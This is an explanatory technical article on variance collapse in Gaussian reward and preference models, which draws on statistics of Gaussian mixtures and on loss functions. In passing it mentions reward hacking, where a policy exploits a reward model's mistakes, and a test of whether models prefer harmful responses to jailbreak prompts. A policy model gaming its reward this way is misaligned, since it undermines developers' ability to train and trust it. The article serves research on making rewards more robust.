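# Variance collapse in reward and preference models with Gaussian outputs

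## What a Gaussian reward model predicts and how it is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers train it on judgements made by people or other AI systems, then use it in place of those judges. It can pick the best of several candidate answers or supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model, called the policy, to make high-scoring responses more likely.

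A Gaussian reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each response, which together define a bell curve of possible scores. In variance collapse, training drives the predicted variance towards zero on training examples, even where the judges disagreed. The training loss improves while this happens, so a developer who watches only that loss will not notice the problem.

### Comparison data and score data

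Reward models are trained on two kinds of judgements, comparisons and scores, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a public dataset of each. In the comparison dataset, MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each rater marked a slight or significant preference for one response, or a tie. In the score dataset, HelpSteer2, three to five raters graded each response separately on a scale from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs.

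Most reward models trained on comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference of two scalar rewards:

P(response 1 preferred) = logistic(r₁ − r₂), where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For score data, developers usually use regression, in which the network predicts the grade and training reduces the squared error. When several raters judged the same item, developers usually keep only the majority verdict. They can instead keep the share of votes as a soft label, so that three votes out of four become 0.75.

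### Why predict a variance

Raters often disagree. Zhang and colleagues found opposed verdicts on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after leaving out pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference. Most of these splits looked like differences of taste or interpretation. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and raters differed over how much detail they wanted. Training the raters may not remove the problem. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had specially trained annotators and members of the public judge the same 209 pairs, and the two groups agreed on 70% of them.

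A single score cannot separately represent disagreement among raters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can express disagreement only by moving the two rewards closer together. A small gap can then mean either that everybody finds the responses about equally good or that the raters are split into camps. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify disputed pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen undisputed one, where 0.5 is guessing. Single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best of their mean-variance models reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, which is better but still weak.

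Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more general reason for wanting a distribution. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users, mostly from high-income families, prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to four users in five and 20 units more useful to the fifth. The mention adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average, yet it loses four comparisons out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs,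 ranks responses by their average chance of winning, so it can rank the answer that mentions the grant low. The standard deviation of the mention's usefulness across users is 8.4 units, and a model that output a similar spread would at least show that the answer's value depends on who is asking.

They call methods that estimate such a spread distributional preference learning. To test these methods, they trained a model on a mix of comparisons judged for helpfulness and comparisons judged for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. They then calculated the share of the total variation in utility that came from differences between the predicted means, with the rest coming from predicted variance. The share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the mixture, so predicted variance made up more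 of the total when there was hidden context.

The other motive is caution. A policy under training drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that it scores highly by mistake, and researchers call the result *reward hacking*. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, argue that scalar rewards make this worse, because the policy has to treat every reward as equally reliable. If a variance is available, an uncertain reward can count for less, and there are several recipes for this:

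- Siththaranjan and colleagues score a response by a low quantile of its distribution. For a Gaussian, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.
- Sun and colleagues subtract a multiple of an uncertainty measure, which they compute from the overlap between a response's bell curve and those of other responses.
- Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, discard or penalise responses whose uncertainty is too high.
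- *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a specific deduction for Gaussian rewards, mean − variance / (2β), where β is the coefficient that sets how strongly RLHF holds the policy near its starting point.

With β = 0.5, the deduction in the last recipe is the variance. A response with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 scores 2, and loses to a response with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.2, which scores 2.46. If the first standard deviation had wrongly shrunk to 0.01, the deduction would nearly disappear and the first response would win.

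There is some evidence that ranking responses by a low quantile of predicted reward, instead of the mean, helps a Gaussian model avoid harmful ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts built to get harmful answers out of a chatbot), each pair containing one safe and one harmful response. Their Gaussian model preferred the harmful response in 30.5% of pairs when they ranked by the mean and in 20.3% when they ranked by the 1% quantile, while its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.4% to 66.4%. An ordinary single-score model preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. Quantile ranking improved on that baseline by only nine pairs, which is suggestive at best.

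### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's predictions can have aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the judgements themselves. If half of all readers love a joke and half hate it, collecting more ratings won't remove the disagreement. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited data, and more data can reduce it (see the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). For example, a reward model trained on very few legal questions may score a legal answer inaccurately even if lawyers would all agree about it.

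It is not always clear whether a predicted variance represents aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their variance describes hidden context and excludes the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Lou and colleagues also use the variance for aleatoric uncertainty, and train several models so that disagreement between them can indicate epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) concentrates on epistemic uncertainty and requires a reward model to output upper and lower confidence bounds on the true reward. Yan and colleagues interpret the standard deviation of a Gaussian output as the model's confidence in its own score. A small variance could therefore mean that raters agree or that the model was trained on many similar examples, but after a collapse it means neither.

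### Density, likelihood and residual

Write μ for the predicted mean, σ for the predicted standard deviation (σ² is the variance) and y for the label, say a rater's grade. The Gaussian density at y is

p(y) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The height of a Gaussian curve is a probability density, and the area under the curve gives probability. The total area is always 1, so a narrower curve must be taller. The height at the centre is about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation, so it exceeds 1 when σ is below about 0.4.

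The *likelihood* is the probability, or probability density, that the model gives to the observed labels, regarded as a function of the model's parameters. Maximum-likelihood training looks for the parameters that make it as large as possible. In practice programs minimise the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the same quantity. For one grade under a Gaussian,

NLL = log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2π).

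The difference y − μ is the *residual*. If the model predicts 3.2 and the rater gave 4, the residual is 0.8. With σ = 1, the NLL is then 0 + 0.32 + 0.92 = 1.24. *Interpolation* means fitting a training label exactly, so that its residual is zero. Large networks can come close to this on many training examples.

With comparison data the label is a choice between two responses, so the likelihood is a true probability and cannot exceed 1.

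### The architecture

A Gaussian reward model starts from a language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and keep the rest, the *backbone*, which turns a prompt and response into a long vector of numbers. They then add a *Gaussian head*, an output layer that computes μ and a measure of spread from that vector. The change is small. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, replaced the last layer of Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, with a linear layer that has two outputs.

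The model's raw output for the spread, t, can be any real number, but the standard deviation σ must be positive. Lou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat t as the logarithm of σ, so that σ = e^t. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the softplus function, σ = log(1 + e^t), and Fang and colleagues use softplus for the variance instead. Both functions always give a positive number, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero. A raw output of −4.6 gives about 0.01 under either function, and −9.2 gives about 0.0001.

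Some reward models predict more than one Gaussian per response. The uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) of Lou and colleagues predicts a separate mean and standard deviation for each graded attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and combines the attribute scores into one reward with a weighted sum. The Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles (BRME) of Yan and colleagues put several Gaussian heads on one shared backbone.

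In all of these designs, σ depends on the text, so the network can predict a wide distribution for a poem that divides raters and a narrow one for an arithmetic answer. It can also assign a tiny σ to a single training example.

### Four training signals

The table lists the four losses used to train Gaussian heads. Response 1 is the one the rater preferred, and Φ(t) is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t.

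| Training signal | Label | Loss for one example | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | Grade y | log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2π) | URM trained by likelihood |
| Normal cumulative function of a standardised difference | Choice between two responses | −log Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)) | Mean-and-variance distributional preference learning |
| Logistic function averaged over a Gaussian difference | Choice between two responses | −log of the average of logistic(z), with z drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² | Probabilistic uncertain reward model (PURM) |
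| Squared error on a sampled reward | Grade or other numerical target y | (μ + ασ − y)², with α drawn afresh from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 | URM trained by regression; BRME |

The second row is the Thurstone model, in which each response has a Gaussian utility and the response with the higher draw wins. PURM, from Sun and colleagues, also draws a Gaussian difference but then passes it through the logistic function, so the rater's choice stays partly random even when both rewards are certain. For a pair with μ₁ − μ₂ = 1 and a combined standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²) of 2, the Thurstone model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.69 and PURM gives it about 0.65. If both standard deviations shrink to zero, the Thurstone probability rises to 1 but the PURM probability rises only to 0.73. The average of the logistic function over the Gaussian difference has no simple formula,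 so Sun and colleagues estimate it by sampling. BRME also starts from comparisons, but Yan and colleagues first train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and convert its predicted probabilities into numerical targets for the squared error.

Suppose one rater gave a response a 4 and the network already predicts a mean of exactly 4. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 raises the density at the label from 0.4 to 4 to 40 and lowers the NLL from 0.92 to −1.38 to −3.69. The loss improves each time the curve narrows, even though there is no new information about how raters differ. A Gaussian narrowed almost to a point on one training label is a *variance spike*. If a second rater now gives the same response a 3, an ordinary disagreement, that grade lies 100 standard deviations from the mean at σ = 0.01. Its NLL is almost 5,000, compared with 1.42 at the realistic σ of 1.

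A loss on comparisons cannot fall below zero, so shrinking σ cannot lower it without limit. Under the Thurstone model, however, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the size of σ has no fixed meaning. The logistic function in PURM does fix a unit, but narrowing the distribution of the reward difference still raises the predicted probability for any pair that the means already order correctly. A network that orders nearly all its training pairs correctly is therefore pushed towards a smaller σ on nearly all of them. Squared error on a sampled reward favours collapse most directly, because any spread adds to the expected loss, which is lowest at σ = 0 however much the raters disagree. Yan and colleagues welcome this shrinkage as a sign of growing confidence, while Lou and colleagues consider it a weakness in modelling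 the raters' noise and use the likelihood-trained URM wherever they need the uncertainty itself.

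## Training on scores: why the likelihood has no maximum

With r for the residual and 0.919 for ½ log(2π), the NLL of one grade is

NLL = 0.919 + log σ + r² / (2σ²).

Only the last term grows when σ shrinks. If the network fits the grade exactly, r is zero, so the last term is zero at every σ and the NLL is 0.919 + log σ. This loss falls without limit as σ approaches zero. Halving σ then always lowers the loss by 0.693 (log 2), so there is no best σ. This is a *degenerate solution*, because the likelihood keeps improving as σ approaches zero even though the fitted distribution no longer reflects the real noise.

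### A response rated 3 and predicted 3

Suppose again that the network predicts a grade exactly, this time a 3. The table shows the NLL of that grade at four values of σ, along with the NLL of a second rater's grade of 4.

| σ | NLL of the 3 | NLL of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.919 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | −1.384 | 48.6 |
| 0.01 | −3.686 | 4,996 |
| 0.001 | −5.989 | 499,994 |

Each tenfold cut in σ lowers the NLL of the score of 3 by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, however small σ already is. Each cut after the first also raises the NLL of the score of 4 about a hundredfold.

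The second rater's 4 keeps σ from shrinking toward zero only if it is in the training data. If both grades are there as separate examples, the network has to give them the same Gaussian, because the prompt and response are the same. The average NLL is lowest, at 0.726, when the mean is 3.5 and σ = 0.5, and a smaller σ would increase it. If the training data contain only the 3, the loss does not reflect the second rating, and the developer discovers the NLL of 48.6 at evaluation, if at all.

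Averaging the two grades into one label also removes the protection, because the network can fit 3.5 exactly and the data no longer contain the disagreement that would have held σ at 0.5. But keeping individual ratings helps only where raters differ. If three raters all gave a 3, the gain from a spike there is three times what it would be with one rating.

### The exact conditions

The likelihood has no upper bound if the network can fit every training label for at least one input exactly and shrink σ there while keeping σ wide wherever its predictions miss. The output function must also allow σ to come arbitrarily close to zero, as the exponential and softplus functions both do. One such input is enough because the training loss is a sum over examples, so if one term falls without limit while the others stay bounded, the total also falls without limit.

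A model with a single σ for all inputs cannot shrink it for only some of them. Take four responses with residuals of 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1. Shrinking the shared σ lowers the NLL of the first response, but below a certain point it raises the total NLL of the other three by more. The best shared variance is the mean squared residual, here 0.375, which gives σ = 0.61 and an average NLL of 0.93. If every response has its own σ, the network can set σ to 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the last three and keep shrinking it for the first. The average NLL is then −0.78 when the first σ is 0.001 and −2.51 when it is 0.000001. A shared σ would also shrink to zero if the network fitted every training grade exactly.

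Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, analyse this failure in neural networks that predict both a mean and a variance. They write the loss in terms of the precision, 1/σ², and point out that only the residual limits the precision, so one exact fit lets it grow to infinity. Constraining the predicted mean to be simple and smooth doesn't reliably prevent this, because even a nearly flat prediction can pass exactly through a label, which they consider fairly likely in practice.

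If a network is flexible enough to choose μ and σ freely at every input, and each input has one label, the loss has no optimum. At an optimum, the derivatives of the loss with respect to μ and σ would both be zero. The first condition gives μ = y, an exact fit, and the second gives σ = |r|. Together they require σ = 0, which does not define a Gaussian. Wong-Toi and colleagues reach the same contradiction more generally, with arbitrary smooth functions in place of the networks.

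The result σ = |r| also shows that σ can be misleading without an exact fit. With one label per response, the best σ for a response is the size of its residual, which gives an NLL of log |r| + 1.419. The NLL is then −0.884 for a residual of 0.1 and −3.186 for a residual of 0.01. Suppose that raters' grades follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and that the network predicts their mean perfectly. About 8% of single grades would still fall within 0.1 of the mean by chance, and a fully flexible σ would be at least ten times too small on those responses. Wong-Toi and colleagues describe this form of overfitting too. When they constrained the mean but left the precision almost free, the predicted standard deviation matched each residual.

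### The same failure in Gaussian mixtures

Statisticians met this problem in Gaussian mixtures long before neural networks. A Gaussian mixture describes measurements as coming from several groups, called components, each with its own mean, standard deviation and weight (its share of the population). The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences (2006) uses a two-component mixture to show that maximum-likelihood estimates do not always exist, and cites *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1956). *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari, 2016) also credits a 1969 paper by Day.

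Suppose the first component is centred on one observation and its σ shrinks to zero. The likelihood is a product with one factor per observation, and each factor is a weighted sum of the two components' densities. The factor for the chosen observation grows without limit, because it is at least the first component's weight times about 0.4/σ. Every other factor stays above a fixed positive number, because the second component still covers the rest of the data, so the product goes to infinity. This doesn't happen with a single Gaussian fitted to measurements that differ, because narrowing it sends the density at the other observations to zero.

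More data do not remove the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and a single Gaussian with σ = 1 fits them reasonably well. Adding a spike with a weight of 1/1,000 on one observation multiplies the likelihood of the other 999 by at least 0.37. The mixture with the spike therefore has the higher likelihood once the spike's σ is below about 0.0004. With a Gaussian head, the other observations need not lose any likelihood, because a flexible enough network can narrow the Gaussian for one response and leave all its other predictions unchanged.

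According to Rocci and colleagues, Kiefer proved in 1978 that the likelihood of a mixture still has a local maximum that approaches the true parameters as data accumulate. A statistician can look for that maximum and ignore the infinite peaks, but the search is difficult because there are also spurious local maxima, where the likelihood is high but finite and the solution has little practical value. Typically, one component of such a solution has a very small variance and weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates for Gaussian Mixtures Are Transcendental* (2015) shows that even for two-component mixtures, there is no fixed limit on the number of critical points, which are places where the likelihood is level in all directions. The paper constructs datasets of tight clusters in which every cluster has its own critical point, so adding clusters adds critical points.

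A spurious maximum in a reward model might be a tiny but finite σ over a few near-duplicate responses with the same grade, which a check for values at or near zero could miss. The reassurance from Kiefer's proof does not extend to a network that can fit every label, because the requirements μ = y and σ = |r| rule out both local and global maxima.

Fitting programs do run into these spikes. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, the standard method for mixtures, repeatedly computes the probability that each component produced each observation, then refits each component's mean and variance using those probabilities as weights. If a component is already narrow and sits on one observation, the other observations receive almost no weight when it is refitted. Its variance therefore shrinks further, which reduces their weight again in the next iteration.

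*Degeneracy in the maximum likelihood estimation of univariate Gaussian mixtures with EM* (Biernacki and Chrétien, 2003) proves that EM converges extremely fast to any degenerate solution if it starts close enough. *Pitfalls in Mixtures from the Clustering Angle* (Biernacki, Castellan and colleagues, 2016) gives a bound on the speed. If the current variance is v, the next one is at most (α/v) × exp(−β/v), where α and β are positive constants. With both constants set to 1 for illustration, a variance of 0.1 falls below 0.0005 in one step, and the next step takes it below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Farther from the degenerate solution, EM can be slow. One run illustrated in the 2016 paper lasts 82 iterations and collapses only at the end, so many iterations without a collapse don't rule out a later one. These speeds are specific to EM, and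 gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, approaches a degenerate solution differently.

Several experiments show when the collapse is common. In *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture*, Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari drew 100 points in the plane from ten Gaussians of the same shape, arranged in a circle, and fitted a ten-component mixture by maximum likelihood. Several of the fitted Gaussians turned into sharp spikes, which is unsurprising with about ten points per component. They note that collapse becomes rarer with more samples and more frequent with more dimensions. *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures* (2008) ran EM from ten starting points on each simulated dataset and found that collapse was also more frequent when the components were further apart.

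A multivariate Gaussian can collapse in one direction while staying wide in the others. For example, the URM of Lou and colleagues predicts a separate Gaussian for each graded attribute, and its likelihood is the product over attributes. Fitting a single verbosity grade exactly can therefore drive the likelihood to infinity, even if the prediction for helpfulness is sound.

Statisticians usually make the likelihood bounded by constraining or penalising the variances. For example, *A Constrained Formulation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions* (Hathaway, 1985) limits how far the components' standard deviations may differ. *Mixture-Models* (Kasa, Hu and colleagues, 2024) mentions the stricter option of using one covariance for all components, which is the mixture version of a shared σ.

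### Heads that predict several Gaussians

A developer who expects raters to split into camps may want a prediction with more than one peak. A *mixture density head* provides this by outputting the weights, means and standard deviations of several Gaussians for each response. It is more prone to collapse than a single Gaussian, because disagreement in the training data no longer prevents collapse.

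For the response with one 3 and one 4 in the training data, the best single Gaussian had σ = 0.5 and an average NLL of 0.726. A mixture density head can put one component on each grade, with equal weights and σ = 0.01, for an average NLL of −2.99, and the NLL falls without limit as σ shrinks further. The same happens if only the component on the 3 narrows while the other stays wide enough to cover the 4, which is the two-component proof applied to a single response.

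In this example, the collapsed prediction's means and weights still show that raters split evenly between 3 and 4, and a developer could calculate a sensible spread from them. But the σ of each component is no longer meaningful, and neither is any NLL computed from it.

### Whole-number ratings

The derivation so far treats a grade as a point on a continuous scale, but in practice raters choose from a few whole numbers. It doesn't matter here whether a dataset such as HelpSteer2 numbers its five grades 1 to 5 or 0 to 4.

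If the grade 3 stands for every value from 2.5 to 3.5, its probability is the area under the curve over that interval, called the probability mass. The table compares density and mass for a Gaussian centred on 3.

| σ | Density at 3 | Probability mass from 2.5 to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.683 |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.988 |
| 0.1 | 3.99 | 0.9999994 |
| 0.01 | 39.9 | 1 (to at least 12 decimal places) |

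At σ = 1, the density at 3 is close to the probability of a 3 and can stand in for it. By σ = 0.1, that probability is almost 1, but the density keeps growing as σ shrinks. Gaussians with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.001 therefore make practically the same prediction, that the rater will give a 3, yet the NLL is 4.6 lower at σ = 0.001. The lower loss comes entirely from treating a rounded grade as an exact measurement.

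Liu, Wu and Meeker (2015), in *Understanding and Addressing the Unbounded "Likelihood" Problem*, argue that this applies well beyond ratings. All recorded data are rounded, so a density only approximates the probability of the observed data, and the likelihood can go to infinity where the approximation fails. *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions* (2010) makes the same point about the Weibull distribution, where an infinite likelihood does not necessarily mean that the parameters make the data probable.

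Whole-number grades also make exact fits more likely, because the same few values recur throughout the data. A network that predicts 3 for a group of similar responses exactly fits every grade of 3 among them. Rounding can also produce exact fits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring values just above 3 are 1/64 apart, so a head that outputs bfloat16 rounds a mean of 3.005 to exactly 3.

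In a set of ratings on a five-point scale, every label is a repeated value. Archambeau, Lee and Verleysen (2003) tested the effect of repeated values in *On Convergence Problems of the EM Algorithm for Finite Gaussian Mixtures*. They generated 300 points in the plane, repeated one randomly chosen point until its copies made up 5% of the data, and fitted five Gaussians with EM. The fit first approached a poor local maximum. Then the component nearest the repeated point collapsed onto it, and the likelihood rose rapidly.

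Repetition also weakens the usual check for overfitting, which is to compute the loss on held-out data. On a continuous scale, a new label almost never equals the predicted mean, so a sufficiently narrow Gaussian gives a very high held-out NLL. But a whole-number label can equal the mean exactly, and a narrow Gaussian then gives that label a very low NLL.

For a single Gaussian, held-out NLL is still a fairly strict test. Compared with σ = 1, a Gaussian with σ = 0.1 centred on a grade lowers the NLL by 2.3 when a rater gives that grade and raises it by 47.2 when a rater is one grade away. It lowers the average NLL only if more than 95% of raters give exactly that grade, and at σ = 0.01 the threshold is 99.9%. Some responses will meet these thresholds, such as a plainly correct arithmetic answer that every rater gives full marks. For those responses, held-out NLL keeps falling as σ shrinks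 far below any value that matters.

A few such responses can distort the average NLL for a whole test set. If a tenth of the held-out grades fall exactly on spikes with σ = 0.000001, the average is 1.38 lower than it would be with σ = 1 on those responses, which could hide poor predictions on the other nine tenths.

With a mixture density head, the held-out test can fail completely. Suppose a head ignores the text and gives every response the same five components, one on each grade, with equal weights and σ = 0.001. The density at each grade is about 80, so the NLL is −4.38 on every held-out rating. A single Gaussian with σ = 1 that predicts every grade exactly has a worse NLL, 0.919. If the NLL is computed from probability mass instead, the five-component head gets 1.61 (log 5), the same as guessing uniformly among the five grades.

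Computing the likelihood from probability mass removes the infinity, because no probability exceeds 1. Liu and colleagues call this the "correct likelihood". But the maximum can still lie at a spike. *Degeneracy in the Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Univariate Gaussian Mixtures* (Biernacki, 2007) shows that, for data grouped into intervals, the likelihood may be highest when one component has zero width inside an interval that contains observations. Biernacki and colleagues give an example with butterfly wings measured to the nearest millimetre. The log-likelihood was −57.86 with a collapsed component and −62.24 without one, so maximum likelihood selected the collapsed fit. In their simulations, collapse was more frequent with wider intervals and smaller samples.

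Grouping also makes the collapse harder to notice. EM approaches a spike very slowly on grouped data, because once a component is much narrower than its interval, narrowing it further hardly changes the likelihood. A user may mistake this slow progress for convergence and report a meaningless variance.

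## Training on comparisons: a bounded loss with a free scale

In comparison data, the likelihood of each recorded choice is already a probability, without the grouping into intervals that grades need. The NLL of a choice therefore cannot fall below zero, so shrinking the variance cannot push the loss to minus infinity.

If the network can order every training pair correctly, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, so training has no finite end point. Under the Thurstone loss, comparisons also do not determine how large the predicted standard deviations should be. Either problem allows σ to become tiny without any evidence that raters agree.

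### Why the scale is free

The Thurstone loss uses four outputs for each pair, μ₁, σ₁, μ₂ and σ₂, but it depends on them only through the *standardised gap*

z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The recorded choice has probability Φ(z), and the loss is −log Φ(z). Adding a constant b to both means leaves z unchanged because b cancels. Multiplying both means and both standard deviations by a positive factor c also leaves z unchanged, because the numerator becomes c(μ₁ − μ₂) and the denominator becomes c√(σ₁² + σ₂²). Fang and colleagues state these two invariances as their Proposition 1. The parameters are therefore *non-identifiable*, meaning that different parameter values give the same probabilities to all possible data, so no amount of data can distinguish between them.

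| Mean gap μ₁ − μ₂ | Each σ | Standardised gap z | Probability of the recorded choice | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.760 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.07 | almost 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 1 | 7.07 | almost 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 10 | 0.707 | 0.760 | 0.274 |

Cutting both standard deviations to a tenth has the same effect on the loss as making the gap between the means ten times larger. A model with σ = 0.1 makes the same predictions as one with σ = 1 if its means are also a tenth as large, so a σ of 0.1 is not by itself evidence of collapse.

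Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged, but rescaling the rewards changes them. The model assumes noise of the same fixed size for every response, which sets the unit of reward. Multiplying a reward gap of 1 by ten raises the predicted probability that the higher-reward response is preferred from 0.73 to 0.99995.

Proposition 1 uses one b and one c for the whole dataset, but every prompt could have its own b and c without changing the predicted probabilities, because raters compare responses to the same prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses a related model with one noise scale per prompt and finds that a single comparison cannot identify that scale. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it tends to give similar prompts similar scales. This similarity comes from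 the network's design, and the raters' choices provide no evidence for it.

The standardised gap also does not determine how the variance is divided between the two responses. Standard deviations of 1 and 1 combine to 1.41, as do 1.41 and almost zero. More responses per prompt help. With k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability, and 2k outputs, two of which are redundant because of b and c. The number of probabilities first reaches the number of free outputs at k = 4, where both are six. But according to *ResponseRank* (2025), the items in RLHF data are typically unique prompt-response pairs, and a model can learn meaningful comparisons only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

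When Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2 preferences, its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. The correlation weakened when they added coarse quality labels for individual responses. They conclude that comparisons alone had not separated quality from disagreement. That is plausible, but a correlation could also arise if raters disagreed more about responses of a certain quality.

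The free scale can affect any ranking that combines μ and σ. Ranking by a low quantile is safe if the whole dataset shares one c, because rescaling multiplies every quantile by the same factor. Ranking by mean − variance / (2β) can change even then, because the mean is multiplied by c and the variance by c². In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the response with mean 3 and σ = 1 scored 2, and the one with mean 2.5 and σ = 0.2 scored higher, at 2.46. Dividing both means and both standard deviations by ten changes no preference probability, but the scores become 0.29 and 0.2496, so the first response now ranks higher. Keeping the original order would require dividing β by ten as well.

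Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by overlap, which avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations and the standardised gap. They chose it because σ alone can mislead, since a response with a wide distribution may still be clearly better than the others if its mean is far above theirs.

### Separable data and Ford's condition

Training pairs are *separable* if some setting of the network's weights gives the preferred response the higher mean in every pair. At such a setting every standardised gap is positive, so halving every σ doubles every gap and lowers every term of the loss. If σ = e^t, the network can halve every σ just by lowering the bias of the output t by 0.693. Repeating this step brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite setting reaches zero. Doubling every mean has the same effect on the loss as halving every σ, so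 whether the means grow or the standard deviations shrink is not determined by the loss and depends on how training proceeds.

A Bradley-Terry model has no σ to shrink, but its rewards can grow without limit in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry loss may have no minimum even with unlimited data, for example if raters always prefer one response to every other. They add a small penalty on squared rewards so that a minimum exists.

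In 1957, Ford gave the exact condition for a finite Bradley-Terry estimate when each item has its own free reward. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) states that for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in the second group must beat some item in the first at least once. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow arrows from every item to every other.

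The condition can fail in two ways. If nobody compared items across two groups, the data give no basis for ranking one group against the other. If one group won every comparison against the other, raising all of its rewards by the same amount always increases the likelihood, which therefore has no maximum. So it is not enough for comparisons to link all the items, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also points out; each group must also win at least one comparison against the other.

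*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) distinguishes three cases, using terms from logistic regression. The table gives a three-response example of each.

| Recorded choices | Case | Bradley-Terry estimate | Lowest total NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beat B, B beat C, A beat C | Complete separation | All gaps grow without limit | 0, never reached |
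| A and B beat each other once, both beat C | Quasi-complete separation | A and B equal, C falls without limit | 1.386, never reached |
| A beat B, B beat C, C beat A | Overlap | All three equal | 2.079, reached |

In ordinary reward-model data, most responses appear in a single pair with a single label, so Ford's condition fails almost everywhere because each winner has never lost. But a network can't set each response's reward independently, so its weights must also be able to order all the pairs correctly. If the output layer receives a vector of 4,096 numbers for each response, each pair has a difference vector, the preferred response's vector minus the rejected one's. When no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, which is possible with up to 4,096 pairs, the output layer can order every pair correctly even if the backbone never changes. Training the backbone as well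 makes this easier. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the result as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, in which the predicted preference probabilities converge to 1.

Butler and Whelan warn that when a classical fitting program reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates do not exist. Developers of neural networks rarely see this sign, because they stop training after a chosen number of steps and always get finite numbers. On separable data, the size of σ relative to the mean gaps therefore depends partly on when they stop.

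Ford's condition does not protect a Gaussian head, because his theorem assumes fixed noise. The Bradley-Terry model fits the cycle in the last row of the table best with three equal rewards. A Gaussian head can fit it better with means of 1, 0 and 0.5 for A, B and C, σ = 0.1 for A and B, and σ = 100 for C. The choice of A over B then has a probability of almost 1, and C's distribution is so wide that the other two choices have a probability of 0.498 each. The total NLL falls from 2.079 to 1.394. The head's outputs now represent near-certainty about A and B and enormous disagreement about C, based on one vote per pair.

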